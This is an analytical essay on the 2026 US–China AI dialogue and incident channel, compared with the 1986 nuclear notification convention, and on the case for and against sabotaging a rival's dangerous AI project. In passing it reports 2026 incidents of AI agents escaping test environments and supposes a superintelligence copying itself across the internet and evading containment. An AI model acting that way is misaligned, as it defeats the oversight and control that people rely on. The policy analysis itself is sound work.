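Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the article appeared a few hours before the White House issued its list of outcomes, which included one on AI. Beijing published its own list on 26 September, the fortieth anniversary of the adoption of the two nuclear accident conventions.

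The White House said that the United States and China had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese text is almost the same, but it calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", places the next exchange "in November 2026" and refers to a channel for "AI incidents" (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)).

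Both governments say they agreed to set up a channel, but neither said in September that one existed, and neither published a signed document. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list does not use it. Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, and an agreement limited to those would not cover any of the 2026 incidents. Trump, however, uses it for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing.

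The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A channel for reporting accidents is compatible with both positions, which may be why the two sides agreed on it so quickly.

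### Bessent's speech and the November round

On 10 November Bessent described the American plans in more detail to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The November wording is closer to an accident notice than the September proposal, which had covered threats to national security and could include a deliberate attack by someone else. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these areas of work, EconoTimes reported.

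It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November the two governments had still not announced a date for it. Two days later, Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed the definition (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

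IANS suggested in September that the promised "next exchange" might be this meeting between the presidents, which produced a statement of shared interest. If the exchange was instead meant for officials to settle how the channel would work, there is no public sign that they did. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The channel and the 1986 convention

The 1986 Early Notification Convention is the obvious model for an arrangement of this kind, and it is far more specific.

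| Term | 1986 convention | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty with 136 parties | Matching statements by two governments |
| What triggers a notice | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety | "Incidents", not defined |
| Who decides | The operating state | Not stated, presumably the operating state |
| Speed | "Forthwith" | "Promptly", in Bessent's account |
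| Who receives it | States at risk, directly or through the IAEA | The other government only |
| Contents | Time, place and nature of the accident, then cause, composition of the release and protective measures | Not stated |
| Contact point | Available at all hours | Staffing not stated |
| Military accidents | Notice of nuclear weapon accidents is voluntary | Not stated |
| After the first notice | Further information as it becomes available | Not stated |
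| Before an accident | No duty to share information | The United States expects an exchange of testing methods |

On paper, the channel goes further than the convention in the last row. Comparing test methods before a model's release could prevent an accident, but it would not let either government examine the other's models.

The convention's threshold is vague too, but officials can measure radiation and compare it with limits that most countries accept. No comparable scale exists for AI incidents. If an agent enters a statistics service by accident, the incident might be worth reporting for what it reveals about the model, even if it does no damage. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides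 needed designated contacts, an agreed classification of incidents, and emergency procedures to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A notice could prevent this only if the other side believed it, and a government that had launched a cyberattack would also have a reason to call it an accident. The convention never had to address this problem because nobody thought the Soviet Union had blown up its own reactor on purpose.

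Sending an honest notice could also hurt the sender, because a rival would learn what the model can do and how badly the laboratory contained it. The sender must also know about the accident. The first reports from Chernobyl misled even the Soviet leaders, and an American president would depend on what a private company chose to report. Lim and Kok point out that the plan does not involve the private sector.

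Earlier lines of communication between Washington and Beijing have sometimes failed. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In September 2026 the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Military officers might well be the first to hear of an AI incident that looked like an attack, so the two arrangements would have to work together.

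### Rivals first, neighbours second

The American and Chinese governments both describe loss of control as a shared risk, but most of their complaints about each other concern intentions. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a technique called distillation. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it, and China called the accusation "groundless". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for slower development on safety grounds and wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up.

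Beijing sees American containment as the danger. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China considers Washington's "zero sum" mindset the main problem. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had sought talks because it feared losing the race, and that it would further tighten controls on Chinese AI (Asia Times (2026)). The United States did restrict China's access to advanced AI chips again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

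Washington pressed China on chips while asking it to share news of accidents, much as it had once suspended safety work with the Russian institute that designed the RBMK because the institute had dealings with Iran. The chip controls did not stop the AI dialogue, perhaps because the negotiators had agreed to keep the two issues separate. No reported European or Chinese response to the 2026 incidents included a threat of sabotage or force. The incidents were too small to show what either government would do about a serious one.

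## What carries over to a rival's uncontrolled AI

Several writers on AI think that governments will one day have to decide how far to go to stop a dangerous project on a rival's territory, and that some will choose sabotage or an air strike. Their argument depends on the risk of an accident that could destroy every country, a risk that was absent in the reactor cases.

### The argument for sabotage

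Hendrycks and colleagues named their deterrence scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the resemblance is loose. A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts the rival's project before it succeeds, so the threat can work even if nobody proves who carried out the sabotage.

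They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They consider it the most likely way for one country to pull far ahead. It is also a likely way to lose control, since people would oversee very little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies of a country attempting this would have good reason for grave concern. Allies have much less cause to fear domination, so this amounts to claiming that fear of an accident could be enough to provoke a hostile response.

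They also think sabotage is feasible. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Enforcing a halt

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international moratorium on large AI training runs. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. Yudkowsky has since said that he did not propose nuclear strikes, but that he would apply the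 rule even to a nuclear-armed country.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect force to be necessary only rarely, because a government that understood the danger would not want to build such a system. They think people who predict cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. For any leaders who do believe those odds, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a clear warning from the major powers and then, if necessary, limited military action, even at the risk of war.

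Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways.

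Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a comparison, as does *If Anyone Builds It*. But those strikes hit a suspected weapons programme in a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so they are weak evidence about a reckless project in a country with its own arsenal.

### What outsiders could see

To sabotage a recursion, a state has to notice it in time. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this requires some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone has built a system smarter than people. He thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. The think tank IAPS, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also expects that months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond to an American project, but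 accepts that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough might take China by surprise.

More time helps only if outsiders can tell the dangerous work from ordinary work. They can estimate a data centre's size and power supply, but they cannot tell from these whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people, but laboratories can move gradually from one to the other. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already have begun. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short post in favour of a shared AI programme, predicts that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight.

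Dangerous projects may also need less hardware in future. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which their treaty starts monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett and Scher write that relying on sabotage is also difficult because laboratories would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch or disrupt the work.

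A strike would achieve little once the system had been copied elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligent AI could easily spread copies of itself over the internet, so the only chance to stop it would be before then. An exposed state could not wait for physical evidence like the fallout that Swedish scientists found in 1986. It would have to act on a prediction, which might be wrong. Western experts' fears about the reactor vessel at Kozloduy 1 proved wrong once Bulgaria let them test the steel. A government that had bombed a data centre would be much less likely to find out that its prediction was wrong.

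### Red lines and escalation

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, but Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has nothing so clear. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

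That example fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. A government knows when it is attacking a power grid, but a laboratory may not know how close it is to losing control, so its managers cannot tell from a vague threat when to stop. A threat against one recognisable method, such as fully autonomous research, would be more useful to them.

It would also give the rival a reason to comply. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a determined rival towards safer methods, and would make it spend money on protection instead of research. This works only if the rival can keep something by complying. A country told to give up autonomous research could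 still use AI in other ways, while a country told to abandon advanced AI altogether has much less reason to obey.

Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but argue that the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In a world where states restrain one another by threatening sabotage, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as only moderate. Threats of sabotage may therefore reduce the risk of losing control but increase the risk of war.

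The likelihood of an open attack depends heavily on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash, of RAND, considered three scenarios for a preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of task. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. An attack seemed relatively more likely from a country that already had AGI and wanted to remain the only one than from countries trying to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept this finding. In discussing the study, the newsletter Import AI raised the question of whether explaining the power of AI to policymakers might itself make an attack more likely.

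Rendall and colleagues also doubt that states would fight over AI for now. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not end a project, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

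### Reasons for restraint that still hold

The state running a dangerous AI project would share its neighbours' interest in avoiding a disaster, much as the owners of Soviet-designed reactors did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. But that interest may be weaker with AI than it was with reactors. Fallout from Chernobyl fell most heavily on Soviet citizens. An AI that spread through the world's computers would not necessarily harm its own country most, while the profits and military power from a successful project would go mainly to that country. Its leaders could therefore rationally accept more risk than a reactor's owner would.

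Nuclear deterrence also still applies, since both leading AI powers have large arsenals. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would change this. A disarming first strike would have to work without a realistic rehearsal, against an enemy that could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its control systems off any network. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a false belief that such a strike would work could also be destabilising.

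Deterrence works less well against secret attacks. Mueller notes that a large air raid would be obvious, but that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert. A government cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify. Between nuclear powers, fear of a rival's AI is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage than to bombing.

Waiting also doesn't protect a state as it does in a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a standoff with the race to AGI in a formal model. In the model, a nuclear first strike costs I to mount, succeeds with probability π, wins a prize worth V if it succeeds, and brings damage D if it fails. It is worth attempting only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)·D)/π. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 910. A state that waits survives, so it has strong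 reason to wait. In the race to AGI, the model gives no such protection to a state that holds back, because its restraint does not make a global catastrophe any less likely.

Early warning would be at least as valuable for AI as for reactors. Kreps thinks the danger of war is greatest during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. A working version of the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 would reduce the time a government spent guessing. Warning also helps a country prepare, as Lithuania did when it bought iodine tablets. Similarly, *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient to disasters on the way to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. That is sensible preparation for a damaging incident, but it would be little use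 against one that nobody could survive.

### Reasons that weaken

A data centre contains nothing like the radioactive material in a working reactor, so a raid might kill staff and interrupt ordinary computing services but would not contaminate a region. This removes what was probably the clearest physical reason for restraint. The Arab Gulf states argued against attacks on Bushehr because the fallout would have ruined their drinking water, but the neighbours of a bombed data centre would have no such reason to object. The laws of war protect data centres under the general rules for civilian objects, but not under the special rules for nuclear power stations.

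Western engineers could hand over tested remedies for a badly run reactor, such as fire doors and simulators, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how to align a highly advanced AI, that is, make it reliably do what people intend. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the tools an AI system can reach, giving it only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it closely, and preparing emergency plans. These measures are comparable to fire doors, and a rival could adopt them without solving alignment. They seem most useful against accidents like those of 2026, in which agents got out of test environments, and least useful against a system clever enough to get round them.

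Safety help can also make an AI project more powerful, which was not a concern with fire doors for Russian reactors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm. Methods that make an AI follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also make it more useful to an army. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing, reports that some supporters of racing argue that safety research mostly needs more capable systems to study. If they are right, sharing safety research without sharing capabilities would be even harder.

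The greatest difference is in the harm. Lithuania, Austria and Norway expected to survive the accidents they feared. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. Their scale starts with minor incidents, rises to disasters that people could contain at great cost, and ends with human extinction, to which they assign a loss of $555 trillion. A government facing extinction could not plan to treat the sick and rebuild afterwards, and it might doubt that it would get another chance to act.

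It would also be harder to tell whether the government feared an accident or an enemy. In the reactor cases a government could usually say which, because a power station that might melt down was not also a weapon. A rival's very capable AI would be dangerous whether or not the rival controlled it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States reassure adversaries that it would not use such an AI to trample them, which might be enough to keep them from going to war. That promise would not address the danger of losing control, because a government cannot promise how a system it no longer controls will behave.

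The attacked state would face the same confusion. An air raid on a rival's data centres would slow its AI programme whatever the attacker's motive, so the attacker could hardly expect anyone to believe it had acted only for safety. Austria's complaints about the safety of Bohunice were easier to believe because the plant's closure gave Austria no military advantage over Slovakia.

### A data centre in the cost formula

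The earlier formula for a hypothetical reactor can show how much these differences matter. It compares the expected loss from waiting, T·p·D, with the expected loss from aid, A + (1 − r)·T·p·D, and from a strike, W + q·R + (1 − s)·T·p·D.

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe over a project's whole life, T·p, is 0.1, and that the damage, D, would be $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's output. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts also put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at roughly one in ten, although this example assumes a smaller disaster. Suppose also that q is 0, since the data centre releases nothing, that the price of aid is negligible, and that aid would remove 30 per cent of the risk (r). A strike is assumed to remove only 50 per cent (s), because copies, hidden sites and other countries' projects would survive it.

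Waiting then has an expected cost of $10 trillion, aid $7 trillion, and a strike $5 trillion plus W, the expected cost of any war that follows. The strike is cheaper than aid only if W is below $2 trillion, which corresponds to a 2 per cent chance of a war costing $100 trillion. More generally, W must be less than (s − r)·T·p·D. The table shows this limit on W, in trillions of dollars, for different values of r and s.

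| Assumptions | Waiting | Aid | Strike, without the war | Strike beats aid if W is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures: r = 0.3, s = 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Aid hardly works: r = 0.1, s = 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Aid works as well as a strike: r = 0.5, s = 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A strike ends most of the danger: r = 0.3, s = 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| A strike only delays the project: r = 0.3, s = 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 8 | Never |

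For the hypothetical reactor, a strike cost more than fifty times as much as aid even if no war followed. For a rival's AI, a strike costs less than aid unless the risk of war is counted, so restraint would depend much more on fear of war. Between the United States and China, that fear should usually be enough to prevent a strike, since an open attack on either one's data centres could easily carry more than a 2 per cent risk of a catastrophic war. A small country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally would have much less protection. If a war with it would cost $4 trillion, the attacker could accept an almost one-in-two chance of war.

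The value of s is probably the most uncertain of these numbers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Destroying one country's leading project might also gain very little time unless the attacker could stop its own companies and everyone else's too. In that case s could fall below r, and a strike would be the worse choice even if it could never lead to war.

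The formula also helps to explain why people who agree about the dangers of war disagree so sharply about force. Using the $555 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to extinction, instead of $100 trillion, raises the limit on W to about $11 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is also raised to 95 per cent, closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the limit rises to about $105 trillion, and even a certain war costing $100 trillion would seem worth accepting. A government that thought the chance was 1 per cent, with damage of $100 trillion, would accept an expected war cost of only $0.2 trillion. Most of the dispute about air strikes is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is, and no state can settle that by looking at a rival's data centre.

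### How safety aid could prolong a dangerous project

Western repairs may have kept some Soviet-designed reactors running for longer, and aid to an AI laboratory could similarly prolong a project. If aid cuts the yearly risk by 30 per cent, the benefit disappears once the project lasts about 43 per cent longer than it would have without aid, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. For a project that would have ended after ten years, that point comes after a little more than fourteen.

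Laboratories could also offset the extra safety by taking risks that the length of the project would not reveal, much as RBMK operators could have done with their richer fuel. A laboratory with better containment might test more dangerous agents or let its systems do more research without supervision. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments and companies complacent.

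The American rule against supplying major reactor parts suggests helping with measures that limit what a system can do and withholding help that would mainly make it more capable. Better isolation for test environments and a way of halting a runaway system would be safer to share. The distinction would be harder to draw than it was in Russia, where the Department of Energy was dealing with physical equipment such as lathes and smoke detectors. Refusing all help would also have a drawback if the rival intended to continue anyway, as Russia did with its RBMKs.

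### Something to withhold

The prospect of European Union membership led states to close reactors that small grants had not. An equivalent incentive for a rival to deal with its uncontrolled AI would have to be very valuable, and the exposed state would need to be able to withhold it without making an accident more likely.

Advanced chips meet part of this test. Beijing has wanted the United States to relax its export controls for years, and the United States could release chips in instalments as China opened laboratories to inspection. But a dangerous project needs chips more than anything else, so this would be rather like rewarding the owner of an unsafe reactor with uranium. Chips that let inspectors check how they were being used would reduce the problem, and Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for this.

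Market access is safer to offer, because losing customers does not make a system harder to control. In the same collection as Kreps, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have a reason to join, because those outside could lose access to lucrative markets. The proposal concerns weapons, but a similar group could demand joint standards for containment and testing. The European Commission already has some power over American companies through market access. China has almost none over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell there, and the United States would have little over a Chinese laboratory working mainly for its own government.

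Access to a market, however large, may not be enough to persuade a state to give up its AI project. Armenia turned down €100 million to close Metsamor because it needed the electricity, and a government convinced that AI will decide which country leads the world might value its project even more. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests reducing the value of winning by replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and assurance. The shared programme proposed in *Towards mutually assured cooperation* would go further, with several states developing AI together under joint oversight. If members gave up their separate projects in return for the benefits, this would come closest to what Lithuania was offered. But Lithuania was joining an existing union much richer than itself. The states that would have to found a shared AI programme are each other's main rivals,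 and the United States and China have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.
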